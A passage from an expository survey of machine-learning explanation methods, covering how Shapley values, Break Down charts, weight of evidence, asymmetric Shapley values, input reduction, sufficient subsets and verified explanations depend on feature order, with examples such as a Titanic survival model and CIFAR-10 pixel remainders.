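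For the boy on the Titanic, SHAP, a widely used method for computing Shapley values, gives +0.41 for age, +0.24 for class and −0.09 for sex. The two charts leave the scores v(age), v(class) and v(age, class) unknown. A third chart by Gosiewska and Biecek shows age and class as a single step of +0.535 from the average, which implies that v(age, class) = 0.943. If SHAP used the same scores, its contributions imply that v(age) is about 0.43 and v(class) about 0.41, give or take a few hundredths. In the table, a tilde marks contributions that rely on these two estimates.

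| Feature | Revealed first | Revealed second | Revealed last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | ~ +0.02 | +0.27 after sex; ~ +0.53 after class | +0.81 | +0.41 |
| Class | ~ 0.00 | −0.07 after sex; ~ +0.52 after age | +0.48 | +0.24 |
| Sex | −0.19 | ~ +0.06 after age; ~ −0.26 after class | +0.02 | −0.09 |

Age contributes anything from almost nothing to 0.81, and never 0.41. Neither age nor class does much alone, which no one could guess from their Shapley values. The value for sex averages over steps in both directions. An additive model in which the three features always contributed +0.41, +0.24 and −0.09 would have exactly the same Shapley values and none of this behaviour. The average is still a fair way to divide the total, but it isn't a description of any step that the prediction takes. (Whether it is at least a good guide to which feature to reveal first is a separate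 question.)

Gosiewska and Biecek also compare LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions for inputs similar to the one being explained. For this passenger it gives −0.16 for age, +0.41 for sex and −0.03 for class. All three signs are the reverse of SHAP's. Gosiewska and Biecek suggest that interactions may explain the disagreement, but the LIME figures may instead describe the probability of death. It would be odd for being male to be the main reason for survival when revealing it first lowers the score by 0.19. Even if the figures do describe the probability of death, the methods would disagree about which feature matters most, since LIME would put sex first and SHAP would put age first.

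### Revealing age and class together

The third chart comes from iBreakDown, an extension of Break Down that can reveal two features in one step. It works as follows:

1. For each feature i, compute its effect alone, Δ_i = v(i) − v(∅).
2. For each pair, compute how far the joint effect departs from the sum of the separate effects, I_ij = v(i, j) − v(i) − v(j) + v(∅).
3. Sort all the Δ_i and I_ij in one list by absolute size. Go down the list and take each entry whose features are all still unused.
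4. Reveal the chosen features and pairs in that order, and draw a bar for each change in the score.

In the Titanic example, I for age and class is about 0.51, far larger than the effect of any single feature. The pair therefore comes first, with a bar of +0.535, leaving +0.021 for sex. Gosiewska and Biecek consider this pairing closer to how the model works, and it removes the contradiction about second class.

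However, the contributions still depend on the order of the features. Being male contributed −0.19 in the first two charts but +0.02 here. If sex came first, the pair would contribute 0.964 − 0.218 = 0.746 instead of 0.535. The new chart correctly shows that sex makes little difference to the prediction for a two-year-old in second class, but a reader could easily take it to mean that sex makes little difference to the model's predictions in general.

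The algorithm can also miss interactions, so a chart without pairs is weak evidence that a model has none. The algorithm keeps a pair together only if the interaction is larger than each feature's separate effect. Otherwise it places the stronger feature first on its own, and the pair can no longer be used. In the AND model with two fair coins, a, b and their interaction all have a size of 1/4, so the tie-break decides whether the chart shows a pair. In the XOR model, the separate effects are zero and the pair stays together. If the output depends on whether three coins show an odd number of ones, every single effect and every pair effect is zero, so the algorithm has no basis for ordering the features. Gosiewska and Biecek note that the same idea extends to larger groups, but the number of groups to check grows quickly.

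### Spread as a warning sign

A check that needs less computation is to draw the chart in many random orders and see how much the bars move. Gosiewska and Biecek do this with 100 orders for the Titanic model. The mean of a feature's contributions across these orders estimates its Shapley value. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the contributions, measures what they call explanation-level uncertainty. They display this range and the full range on top of the ordinary bars.

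The "uncertainty" in a feature's contribution is its spread across orders, which comes from interactions in the model (and, under conditional averaging, from correlated features as well) rather than from noise. Drawing more orders won't remove it, because the model, the passenger and the data stay the same throughout. When the spread is close to zero for every feature, the order hardly matters and the claim about contributions is safe to make.

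The full range is more informative than the interquartile range here. Suppose a model checks whether ten fair coins show an odd number of heads. The first nine coins revealed contribute nothing, and the last contributes 1/2 or −1/2. Each coin comes last in only a tenth of the orders, so its interquartile range is zero, as it would be for one that the model ignores.

To find out how common interactions are, Gosiewska and Biecek ran iBreakDown on 28 public data sets with two-class outcomes. For each data set, they trained a random forest and three gradient boosting models, which add up many small decision trees. The three boosting models used trees of depth one, two and three, respectively. Gosiewska and Biecek explained 50 predictions per model, 5,600 in all. The paper reports that about 71% of the explanations had at least one interaction, but the counts in its tables total 2,036, or 36%.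 Based on those counts, the share was 51% for random forests and 46%, 33% and 15% for gradient boosting with trees of depth three, two and one.

The 15% is suspicious because a tree of depth one splits on a single feature, so a sum of such trees has no interactions. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute it to correlations in the data, but under marginal averaging each feature of an additive model contributes the same amount in every order, however correlated the features are. The cause may instead be the conversion to probabilities. Gradient boosting classifiers usually add up their trees as log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and then convert the sum to a probability p. Suppose two features each add 2 to log-odds that start at −4. The probability goes from 0.02 to 0.12 to 0.50, so whichever feature comes first contributes 0.10 and the other 0.38. The algorithm also has no minimum size for an interaction,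 so the counts may include some that are too small to matter.

### Weighing evidence in log-odds

An explanation in log-odds avoids the distortion from the conversion. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, build one on the weight of evidence, an idea that the statistician I. J. Good popularised. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, it is

woe(h : e) = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ].

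By Bayes' rule, this is how much the evidence adds to the log-odds of h. If a fever is twice as likely in patients with flu as in patients without it, learning of the fever doubles the odds of flu, whatever they were before, and so adds log 2 to the log-odds. The starting odds appear separately. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues hope this will stop people from forgetting how common or rare flu is.

When the evidence consists of several features, the chain rule of probability splits the weight into steps:

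woe(h : e₁, …, e_n) = Σ log [ P(e_i | e₁, …, e_{i−1}, h) / P(e_i | e₁, …, e_{i−1}, not h) ].

Each term measures how much e_i adds once the earlier features are known. This is the telescoping sum again, with log-odds in place of probabilities. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the features might affect the values. They suggest choosing an order based on known independence between features, or otherwise at random or by size.

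In the Titanic example, the contributions of age and class still depend on the order of revelation when we measure them in log-odds. If we treat each score as the probability of survival given the features revealed so far, the boy starts at log-odds of −0.37 and ends at 3.29. Sex comes first in both orders and contributes −0.91. When class comes before age, class contributes −0.44 and age +5.01. When age comes before class, age contributes +1.21 and class +3.35. Being two years old therefore multiplies the odds of survival by about 149 in the first order and by about 3.4 in the second, while being in second class lowers the odds in the first and raises them in the second. This interaction between age and class is a property of the model, not an artefact of the probability scale.

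The conditional probabilities in the chain rule are hard to estimate for most models. When a full estimate isn't feasible, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues use naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each outcome class. The weights then no longer depend on the order, but only because the approximation ignores interactions. Adding the separate weights of sex, age and passenger class would give the boy a survival probability of roughly a quarter.

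When there are many possible classes, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also divide the explanation into stages. A doctor might first want to know why the model favoured viral over bacterial diseases, and then why it chose flu over the other viral ones. Each stage shows the starting odds, the weight of each feature and the total. If the classes have no natural grouping, the algorithm looks for a split that the evidence strongly supports and that keeps about half of the remaining classes, so eight classes take about three stages. They use "sequential explanations" to mean this sequence of eliminated classes, and all the features within a stage appear together.

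Ten machine-learning practitioners tried the display in interviews, spending about 1.7 hours each on a tutorial and a set of questions. The model sorted news articles into six categories from 59 features. Participants could choose between the staged explanation and a one-shot explanation, which compares the predicted category with all the others at once. Seven of the ten answered accurately with the staged explanations, and one described them as a "story of how the prediction was made". Seven participants also struggled with starting probabilities during the tutorial, and two gave wrong answers because they confused negative weights with negative feature values. More experienced participants were wary of the automatic grouping of classes.

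This is only modest evidence for staged explanations. The questions were about why the model had ruled out particular classes, and Alvarez-Melis and colleagues designed them so that one-shot explanations couldn't answer them precisely. The study also didn't test whether people understand features better when shown them one at a time, since nobody saw them that way.

### Allowing only causal orders

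Others respond to order dependence by arguing that some orders make more sense than others. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) still average over orders but let the user weight each order differently. This preserves the properties that single out the Shapley value, except for symmetry, the rule that features which change every score equally get equal shares. They drop symmetry because, if one feature fully determines another, we may want to give the cause all the credit instead of splitting it between the two.

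In what they call the distal approach, only orders that put causes before their effects count. The proximate approach reverses this and puts effects first. With no causal knowledge, all orders count equally and the result is the ordinary Shapley value. With a complete causal order, only one order remains and the result is a single Break Down chart. Frye and colleagues use conditional averaging throughout, and give three examples:

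- A neural network predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Sex has a fairly small Shapley value, but it has the largest value of all when age, sex, race and native country must come before the other eight features. It predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, and so takes credit that would otherwise go to them.
- Two models learn from invented college admissions. In one data set, men do better only because more women apply to the competitive department. In the other, men also benefit from referrals that the data don't record. When department must come before gender, gender gets zero in the first case and a positive value in the second.
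- A model detects epileptic seizures in one-second recordings of brain activity, revealed in order of time. The contributions fall about a hundredfold after 25 of the 178 time steps, while the Shapley values stay spread over the whole recording. The running total closely follows the accuracy of separate models trained on only the first part of the signal.

The seizure result is a well-supported sufficiency claim, because the running total is the score of a prefix and Frye and colleagues checked it against other models. The census result is harder to interpret because, as in the y² model, conditional averaging could give sex a large value even if the network never used it. That value depends as much on how sex is linked to other features in society as on the network.

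Fewer orders can also mean less computation. In *Beyond Shapley*, Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) study data in which one feature influences all the others, which are otherwise independent. For such data, ordinary Shapley values are intractable even for trivial models, but asymmetric ones can be computed in polynomial time for some models, such as decision trees. When the causal graph is a tree, they group the orders that place the same features before the one being explained. That feature's causes always come before it and its effects always come after, so the groups differ only in which of the other features come before it. For other graphs, they sample causal orders at random.

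The main objection to causal orders is that they can credit the wrong feature. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, point out that the distal approach assumes later features get only the credit left over from earlier ones. This works when the features carry overlapping information, but when they interact, the later feature also gets all the credit for the interaction. For example, if the outcome is the product of two independent features with mean zero, the first revealed explains none of the variance and the second explains all of it, even though their roles are identical.

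The Titanic model has the same problem. A ticket can't affect a passenger's age or sex, so class must come last. Class then gets +0.48, twice its Shapley value, while age drops from 0.41 to about 0.14. The method is meant to favour root causes, but here it gives most of the credit to class, the only feature that isn't one. These scores probably come from marginal averaging, so the figures only illustrate the point.

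Kelen and colleagues also find the pattern in real data on crime in American communities. On its own, the share of people aged 12 to 29 explains 7.6% of the variance in violent crime, and the share of men who have never married explains 9.2%. Together they explain 22.7%, more than the sum of these figures, although we might expect less because the two are closely correlated. Whichever is added second therefore contributes well over what it explains alone.

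Their remedy is to use models that add up a separate function of each feature and, for classifiers, to explain log-odds, since probabilities don't add. This removes most of the problem, though two features that share the same noise can still be informative only in combination. Additive models may also be less accurate. On air-quality data from five Chinese cities, the additive model left 83% of the variance unexplained, while the unrestricted one left 63%. On the crime data, the gap was only about three percentage points. An additive model is a reasonable choice for the crime data, but for the air-quality data it would be easier to explain and much less accurate.

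Causal orders also depend on causal knowledge that the user has to supply. The software package *shapr* (2025) computes asymmetric values and takes a partial causal ordering as input. For a related method, causal Shapley values, the user must also specify which groups of features have hidden common causes. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal assumptions cancel the benefits, and advise having an expert check the assumptions. A reader could not detect a wrong order from the chart, because the bars would still add up.

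In some cases, though, a causal order prevents a serious misreading. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine patients who eat breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Diabetes and carbohydrates both raise the reading, but breakfast does not affect whether a patient has diabetes. They assume that 15% of patients have the disease. One patient has a glucose reading of 140 and a carbohydrate intake of 100, well above the average of 60. If the explanation reveals the reading first, the probability of diabetes rises from 0.15 to 0.61, and breakfast then lowers it to 0.02, a contribution of −0.59. If it reveals breakfast first, as the causal order requires, breakfast contributes nothing, and the reading lowers the probability by 0.13 because it is unremarkable after such a meal.

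Martin and Haufe propose a different solution, which keeps all the orders but changes how the earlier features enter the score. Their method calculates what would happen if someone had set those features to their values instead of observing them. Setting the glucose level breaks its connection with both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast contributes zero in either order. Like the distal approach, this method requires knowing the causal structure of the data. The contribution of −0.59 accurately describes how the best possible predictor responds when breakfast is revealed last, but it should not be read as the effect of breakfast on diabetes.

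## Removing words and pixels while the prediction holds

A contribution chart needs a bar for every feature because it has to account for the whole prediction. An explanation can list just a few words or pixels if it only has to show that they are sufficient for the prediction. Researchers usually find them by backward elimination, the greedy search that starts from the full input and removes features. The features that remain often look like nonsense rather than a reason for the prediction, and researchers disagree about what that means.

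### Questions cut down to one word

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, call their version input reduction. They define the importance of a word x_i as the fall in the probability of the predicted label y when someone deletes that word from the text x:

g(x_i | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without x_i).

The method deletes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the others, and repeats until another deletion would change the prediction. To save time, Feng and colleagues estimate importance from the model's gradient. They report that this picks the same words as testing the deletion of each word in turn. They also use beam search, which follows several sequences of deletions at once and finds shorter inputs that keep the same prediction.

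They tested three tasks in which the model receives two inputs, and shortened only one. In SQuAD, the model answers a question by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. One SQuAD question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to "did". The model still selected the right phrase, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Across the full data sets, confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

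Feng and colleagues then gave crowd workers either the original texts or the remainders, using examples that the model had answered correctly:

| Task | Average words left | People's score on the original | People's score on the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI (mean of the three labels) | 1.50 | 69.3 | 47.0 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 76.1 | 40.6 |

Other workers saw each remainder next to a random selection of the same number of words, and chose between them almost evenly.

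In one example, a paragraph names the places where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before the Super Bowl, and the question is about the Broncos. The loop deletes "Broncos" first. Nobody could answer the question after that, but the model's confidence stays at about 0.9 until the final deletion. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would be a simple follow-up test. It gives an ordinary question with a different answer, so a model that kept its original answer would not be using the team's name.

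The deletions also change the importance scores. In another question, "advertisement" is the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third, after the loop deletes only one other word. A heat map of the full question therefore can't predict the order in which the loop deletes words.

### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, use backward elimination to find several reasons for the same decision. They choose a threshold τ for the model's score f and look for small sets S with f(x_S) ≥ τ, where x_S is the input with every feature outside S masked. The mask is the feature's average value in the data. Their procedure has three steps:

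1. Starting from the full input, mask the feature whose loss lowers the score least. Repeat until every feature is masked, and record the order.
2. Starting from the fully masked input, restore the features in the reverse of that order and stop once the score reaches τ. The restored features are a sufficient input subset.
3. Mask that subset permanently and repeat the first two steps on the other features. Stop when those that are left no longer reach τ together.

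Reversing the removal order gives a sequential explanation, and the subset is its shortest prefix that reaches the threshold.

The first step continues even after the score has fallen below τ, because the score can recover. Suppose a sentiment model gives "not bad, great" a score of 0.90, and τ is 0.70. Deleting "not" lowers the score to 0.68, and deleting either of the other words instead lowers it more. A loop that stopped when the score fell below τ would keep all three words, even if "great" alone scores 0.95. Carter and colleagues' procedure would go on to delete "bad" and find "great".

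No single feature can be dropped from a subset found this way. If one could, the search would have reached a smaller set that also passed, and the restoration would have stopped there. A smaller sufficient set may still exist that the search did not reach. The subset is also sufficient only when the other features take their average values. Guaranteeing sufficiency for other values requires formal verification.

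One beer review in the study yields three separate subsets of words, each enough for the model to predict a good rating for aroma. Since the subsets can't overlap, the list stays short, but the procedure can miss reasons that share a feature. In the beer-tasting program of Camburu and colleagues, "Tastes" and "good" are sufficient, and so are "Tastes" and "refreshing". After the procedure finds one pair and masks it, the only useful word left is not enough by itself, so the procedure never finds the other pair.

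Carter and colleagues also compared their subsets with attributions. They ranked the words of each review by LIME and by integrated gradients, another attribution method, and kept as many of the top words as their own subset contained. The model's score on these words was often far below the threshold. When they kept enough words to pass, the lists became much longer. A list of the features with the highest attributions is therefore not, in general, a sufficient set. (The test favours their method, which searches for exactly what the test measures.)

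A better test used 422 neural networks that predict whether a protein will bind to a stretch of DNA. Biologists know many of the binding patterns, and the sufficient subsets matched them more closely than the other methods' selections did. The features left after backward elimination can therefore be meaningful, at least when the model has learned something that experts recognise.

### Five per cent of the pixels

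Image classifiers gave stranger results. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied the same backward selection to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They kept the last 5% of pixels in each image, about 51 out of 1,024, and blanked the rest. They also trained new classifiers on these remainders and on random selections of the same size. The table gives the accuracy of three standard networks in per cent:

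| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Full images | Selected 5% | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| Full images | Random 5% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

The original networks' average confidence was slightly higher on the selected pixels than on the full images. Four people who saw only the selected pixels of 100 images were right 19.2% of the time, while people who see full CIFAR-10 images are right roughly 94% of the time. But the four saw no training images, so part of the gap may come from unfamiliarity with such pictures.

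ImageNet photographs have too many pixels to mask one by one, so Carter and colleagues ranked the pixels by gradient and masked many at each step. The Inception v3 classifier needed about 9% of an image on average to reach 90% confidence. In a picture of a pizza, the remaining pixels were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and in a picture of a traffic light, they were in the sky. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a model confidently classifies an image from pixels that mean nothing to a person.

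The positions of the remaining pixels are weaker evidence than the fact that they suffice for the prediction. Many of the pixels left for ResNet20 lay along the bottom edge of the image, which Carter and colleagues traced to how their search broke ties. When they ran the gradient version on CIFAR-10, its pixels also gathered near the edges, unlike those from the original search. They correctly reply that every subset is sufficient whichever search finds it, but this doesn't justify their conclusion that the ImageNet model "relies heavily on image backgrounds", because the search may have favoured the borders there too.

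### Two readings of a meaningless remainder

Carter and colleagues believe the remaining pixels contain real patterns that people can't see but that help the model on new images from the same source. Others think a nearly blank image or a one-word question is too unlike the training data to show much about how the model handles a full input. Feng and colleagues take a version of this view. They think the prediction stays the same on one-word questions mainly because the model is overconfident, since it was never trained to be unsure about fragments.

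The high accuracy of the original networks on the selected pixels can't settle the matter. The search chose those pixels, out of a vast number of possible sets, because they kept the predicted class's score high. The more informative result is that new networks trained only on the remainders do almost as well as networks trained on full images. An ImageNet classifier trained on 10% of each image's pixels reached 71.4% on matching remainders, compared with about 77% for the original model on full images. Carter and colleagues conclude that the patterns exist in the data and are not a quirk of one model's confidence. (Other researchers retrain models to score rankings of features, which is a different use of the same technique.)

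However, the selected pixels might reveal the class by where they are. Suppose the search kept pixels in the top half of the image whenever the first network predicted "bird", and in the bottom half whenever it predicted "ship". A new network could learn these two classes from the positions alone, even if every pixel were the same colour. Carter and colleagues partly guarded against this by having the search follow the predicted class instead of the true one, so the positions could not reveal the right answer where the first network was wrong. But the positions could still reveal the first network's prediction, which is right more than nine times in ten. Randomly selected pixels don't have this problem, and networks trained on them reached just over 50% accuracy. This shows that a few pixels do contain information about the class, though perhaps much less than the figures above 90% suggest.

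Another result suggests that the remainders depend on the particular network. Carter and colleagues gave one ResNet18's remainders to a second ResNet18 that differed only in its random initialization. The first network classified 94.8% of them correctly and the second only 25.8%. They infer that the data contain many usable patterns and that each network learns different ones. The same result would follow from Hase and colleagues' argument about accidents of training. The experiment is consistent with both explanations, but it shows that most of these remainders aren't evidence about image classifiers in general.

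Text remainders are less tied to a single model. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, reduced questions from six data sets and tested several explanations:

- If the cause were poor confidence estimates, better-calibrated models should need more words. But BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, cut SQuAD questions from 11.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 2.3, and was more confident about the remainder than the original in 85% of cases.
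- If the cause were chance in training, models with different random starts should keep different words. Their remainders had a similarity of 57%, compared with 14% for randomly shortened questions.
- If the cause were a quirk of one data set, the remainders should be useless to models trained on another. In fact, such models recovered 46.6% of the accuracy lost by shortening the questions at random.

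These results make it likely that the remainders contain some signal that question-answering models share, though the signal may have an ordinary explanation. The paragraph stays whole, so the real sufficient set is the paragraph plus the remaining words, and for SQuAD the most common remainder, at 40%, is no words at all. A model can often guess which phrase in a paragraph someone would ask about. The question was therefore unnecessary for the prediction, but the model may still have used it when it was present.

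Retraining is another way to test the disagreement. Feng and colleagues trained their models further, rewarding them for being unsure about the remainders. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed, but the average SQuAD remainder grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words, and people's score on the remainders rose from 31.7 to 51.6. One remainder changed from "Did" to "spend Astor money on?". Training on randomly shortened inputs had no such effect. Confidence in fragments therefore seems unnecessary for answering ordinary questions of the same type. Longpre and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested the models on other data sets, where the score fell by 2.7 points on average. They suggest that the training may have removed something useful, but the effect varied so much between data sets that the result only weakly supports this explanation.

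Hase and colleagues instead add copies of the training texts with 50% to 95% of the words hidden, and train the model to give each copy the original label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six data sets and made the models much more robust to hidden words. The few words left after removal are better evidence of what such a model has learned. But the method explains the retrained model, so it can't be applied to one already in use.

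Carter and colleagues similarly dropped a fifth of the pixels from images at random during both training and testing. The networks then needed larger sufficient subsets. Their accuracy rose by about five or six points on blurred and otherwise corrupted images and fell by one to three on clean ones. Averaging the outputs of several networks also made the subsets larger. Carter and colleagues think that both changes stop a model from depending on a single fragile pattern. Dropping pixels also makes masked images more like the training images, so either explanation could account for the larger subsets.

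### Newer vision and language models

The networks in these experiments are small by current standards, but Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) looked for minimal sufficient pixel sets in 15 ImageNet classifiers, including some with around a billion parameters, in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*. Their tool tests many combinations of masked regions, ranks the pixels by how often they help to preserve the class, then adds them to a blank image in that order until the original class returns. The sets averaged about a quarter of the image for the older Inception models and 5% to 8% for the newer ConvNext and EVA models. The models also kept different pixels. The average overlap between the best models of each type was between 0.14 and 0.30, where 0 means no shared pixels and 1 means identical sets.

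It is unclear whether a small set is a bad sign. Carter and colleagues treat larger sets as better because people recognise more in them. Kelly and colleagues suspect that very small sets may indicate overfitting, but they also suggest that models with large sets are worse at handling mostly blank images. If so, a set's size reflects how well the model tolerates blanking as well as what the model uses. Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for misclassified images, while Kelly and colleagues found sets larger by 2.6% of the image area.

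The two groups define sufficiency differently, which may contribute to the disagreement. Carter and colleagues require a fixed level of confidence, while Kelly and colleagues require only that the original class still score highest, even at very low confidence. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) uses a third definition. It blurs everything outside a set of image regions and accepts the set if the class keeps 90% of its original score. Kelly and colleagues object to relative thresholds like this because a set can pass even when another class scores higher. If the original score was 0.40, for example, a set that scores 0.36 passes even if another class now scores 0.50.

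Some of the effect of masking may be easy to correct. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) studies the bias that arises when a model not designed for missing data receives a masked input. The paper calls this bias "superficial" because a linear adjustment to the model's final scores was enough to reduce it, although some types of model may be harder to correct, according to the paper. The adjustment leaves the original model unchanged, unlike the retraining that Hase and colleagues propose.

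Models that take both images and text can give the same benchmark answers when the relevant part of the image is masked. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) measured a model's support for the answer "yes" on 149 questions about images where "yes" was correct. Every kind of masking lowered that support, and with no image at all, average support fell almost to the point where the model would be undecided. Unlike the fragments of Feng and colleagues, these partial inputs made the model less sure, and a search that checked only the answer would have missed the drop in confidence.

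Much of the recent work on language models removes words to make prompts cheaper rather than to explain an output. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortens prompts that contain worked examples while preserving the content of the output. Across 12 combinations of model and randomness setting, it removed 65% of the characters on average. It removed about 86% for Llama-3.3-70B and about 52% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The paper concludes that larger models tolerate more removal, but size can't be the only factor, since it removed only 44% for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) ranks tokens by attribution and keeps the top ones, and reports that most models maintain their performance on four tasks after a 20% cut. The two papers' figures measure different things, so they don't show that searching works better than ranking.

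A prompt that still works after losing most of its text was redundant, but the model may have relied on different text when it had the full prompt. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) finds that pruning can improve performance, so the deleted words had been affecting the model. A word's meaning also does not reliably predict its effect. In *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025), removing "the" made almost no difference, while removing "a" lowered performance. The paper speculates that models may use such words to store intermediate results. If so, the text left after pruning could look meaningless and still contain words that the model needs.

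*Prompt Minimization* (2026) looks for the shortest prompt that is still natural language, in the hope that short prompts will show which information models rely on. Requiring natural language rules out remainders like "did practice Super?", so a surprising result would be harder to dismiss as a reaction to strange input.

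## Verified explanations and the order in which features are tested

Backward elimination checks only one replacement value, such as a mask or an average, for each removed feature. A verifier is a program that can check a whole range of values instead. Given a neural network and a range of inputs, it either proves that the prediction is the same across the range or finds an input for which it changes. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) uses a verifier inside the elimination loop, so the features left at the end are provably a sufficient set.

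### The definition and the loop

The proof covers changes up to a chosen distance ε from the actual input. Suppose A is the explanation and B contains all the other features. A is a robust explanation if, for every input x′ that has the same values as x on A,

‖x′_B − x_B‖ ≤ ε implies |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ.

For a classifier, δ is 0, so the class must stay the same. For a network that outputs a number, δ is the largest change in that number the user will accept. One of the networks that Wu and colleagues explain, for example, estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line. With the distance measure in their worked example, every feature in B may change by up to ε simultaneously.

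A robust explanation is optimal if no feature can move from A to B, meaning that for each feature in A, some change of at most ε to that feature and those in B alters the prediction. An optimal explanation is therefore minimal, but another robust explanation may contain fewer features.

The loop works as follows:

1. Choose an order for the features and start with B empty.
2. Take the next feature and ask the verifier whether the prediction can change when this feature and everything in B vary within ε, while all other features stay fixed.
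3. If it can't, add the feature to B. If it can, put the feature in A and save the input that the verifier found.
4. Continue until every feature has had its turn.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with nine features, tested from first to last:

| Feature tested | Features that vary | Can the prediction change? | Goes into |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | B |
| 2 | 1, 2 | No | B |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | No | B |
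| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Yes | A |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | Yes | A |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | No | B |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | No | B |
| 8 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 | Yes | A |
| 9 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 9 | No | B |

The explanation consists of features 4, 5 and 8. Each comes with a counterfactual, a nearby input that gets a different prediction. Feature 4 was tested before feature 8, but the order of testing does not rank features by importance.

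A verified explanation can contain features that look irrelevant. Wu and colleagues find that the explanation for a handwritten "2" includes black background pixels as well as the white pixels of the digit. Turning some of the black pixels white could make the image a "0" or a "3", so they must stay black for the prediction to be safe.

### Why one prediction can have several minimal sets

The result is sufficient because the features in B pass the verifier's test together, not just one by one. It is minimal because a counterexample remains valid as B grows. When feature 4 fails its test, the verifier has found an input that changes only features 1 to 4 and gets a different prediction. Features 1 to 3 stay in B until the end, so the same input still shows that feature 4 can't join them. One pass is enough because letting more features vary only adds inputs that might change the prediction.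 By contrast, the unverified search of Carter and colleagues had to continue past its threshold because the model's score could recover after further deletions.

The proof of minimality assumes that the verifier always returns an answer. If it returns no answer for a feature, the loop has to keep that feature in A. The set is still sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary.

Neither proof depends on the order in which features are tested, but that order can affect which set the testing produces. Suppose a model computes x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃), all three features are 1, and each may change to 0.

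- If the loop tests x₁ first, x₁ can vary because x₂ and x₃ keep the output at 1. Now x₂ has to stay fixed, because the output would be 0 if both x₁ and x₂ were 0. The same is true of x₃, so the explanation is {x₂, x₃}.
- If the loop tests x₂ first, x₂ can vary because x₁ keeps the output at 1. So can x₃, for the same reason. Then x₁ has to stay fixed, and the explanation is {x₁}.

Two of the six possible orders start with x₁ and give {x₂, x₃}. The other four give {x₁}. Both sets are minimal, but {x₁} is the smallest.

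Finding a minimal set takes one query per feature, and answering each query is NP-complete for networks built from piecewise-linear functions. Finding the smallest set is harder still, and Wu and colleagues consider it too much computation for large networks and images. They instead try to get close to the smallest set by choosing a good order in which to test the features.

### Sensitivity order against random order

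They start with the features that seem to matter least, hoping to move many of them into B before testing the important ones. The loop tests features from the least to the most sensitive, where a feature's sensitivity is defined as the fall in the predicted class's score when only that feature changes, either to zero or to the opposite end of its range.

Ordering features by sensitivity can't help in the OR model, because changing any one feature leaves the output at 1, so all three sensitivities are zero. Shapley values do differ. If hidden features are independent fair coins, the Shapley value is 5/24 for x₁ and 1/12 for each of the others. Testing the features with the lowest values first leads to the smallest set.

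In practice, the sensitivity order does shorten explanations. Wu and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and on GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs with 1,024. They set ε to 5% for the digits and 0.5% for the signs. The table also shows Anchors, an earlier method that divides an image into segments and looks for a few that almost always preserve the prediction when something else replaces the rest:

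| Method | MNIST pixels | MNIST seconds | GTSRB pixels | GTSRB seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX, sensitivity order | 180.6 | 174.8 | 357.0 | 853.9 |
| VeriX, random order | 294.2 | 157.5 | 383.5 | 814.2 |
| Anchors | 494.9 | 13.5 | 557.7 | 26.2 |

A random order leaves 63% more pixels on MNIST but only 7% more on GTSRB. To see how much a single image's explanation can vary, Wu and colleagues also ran 100 random orders on each of the first ten MNIST test images. The sets varied in size, and the sensitivity order almost always gave a smaller set than the random orders did, often by a wide margin. Every set from a random order still comes with the same kind of proof as the set from the sensitivity order.

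Anchors is much faster than VeriX but offers no proof. To test Anchors, Wu and colleagues kept the pixels in each explanation and overlaid the image with others from the same data set. After 10 overlays, 85% of the MNIST explanations and 72% of the GTSRB explanations had preserved the prediction every time. After 1,000 overlays, the figures were 37% and 15%. They list VeriX at 100% in the same comparison, but the results aren't directly comparable because the proof for VeriX covers brightness changes of 5% or 0.5%, while an overlay can turn a black pixel white. VeriX explanations might fail the overlay test too.

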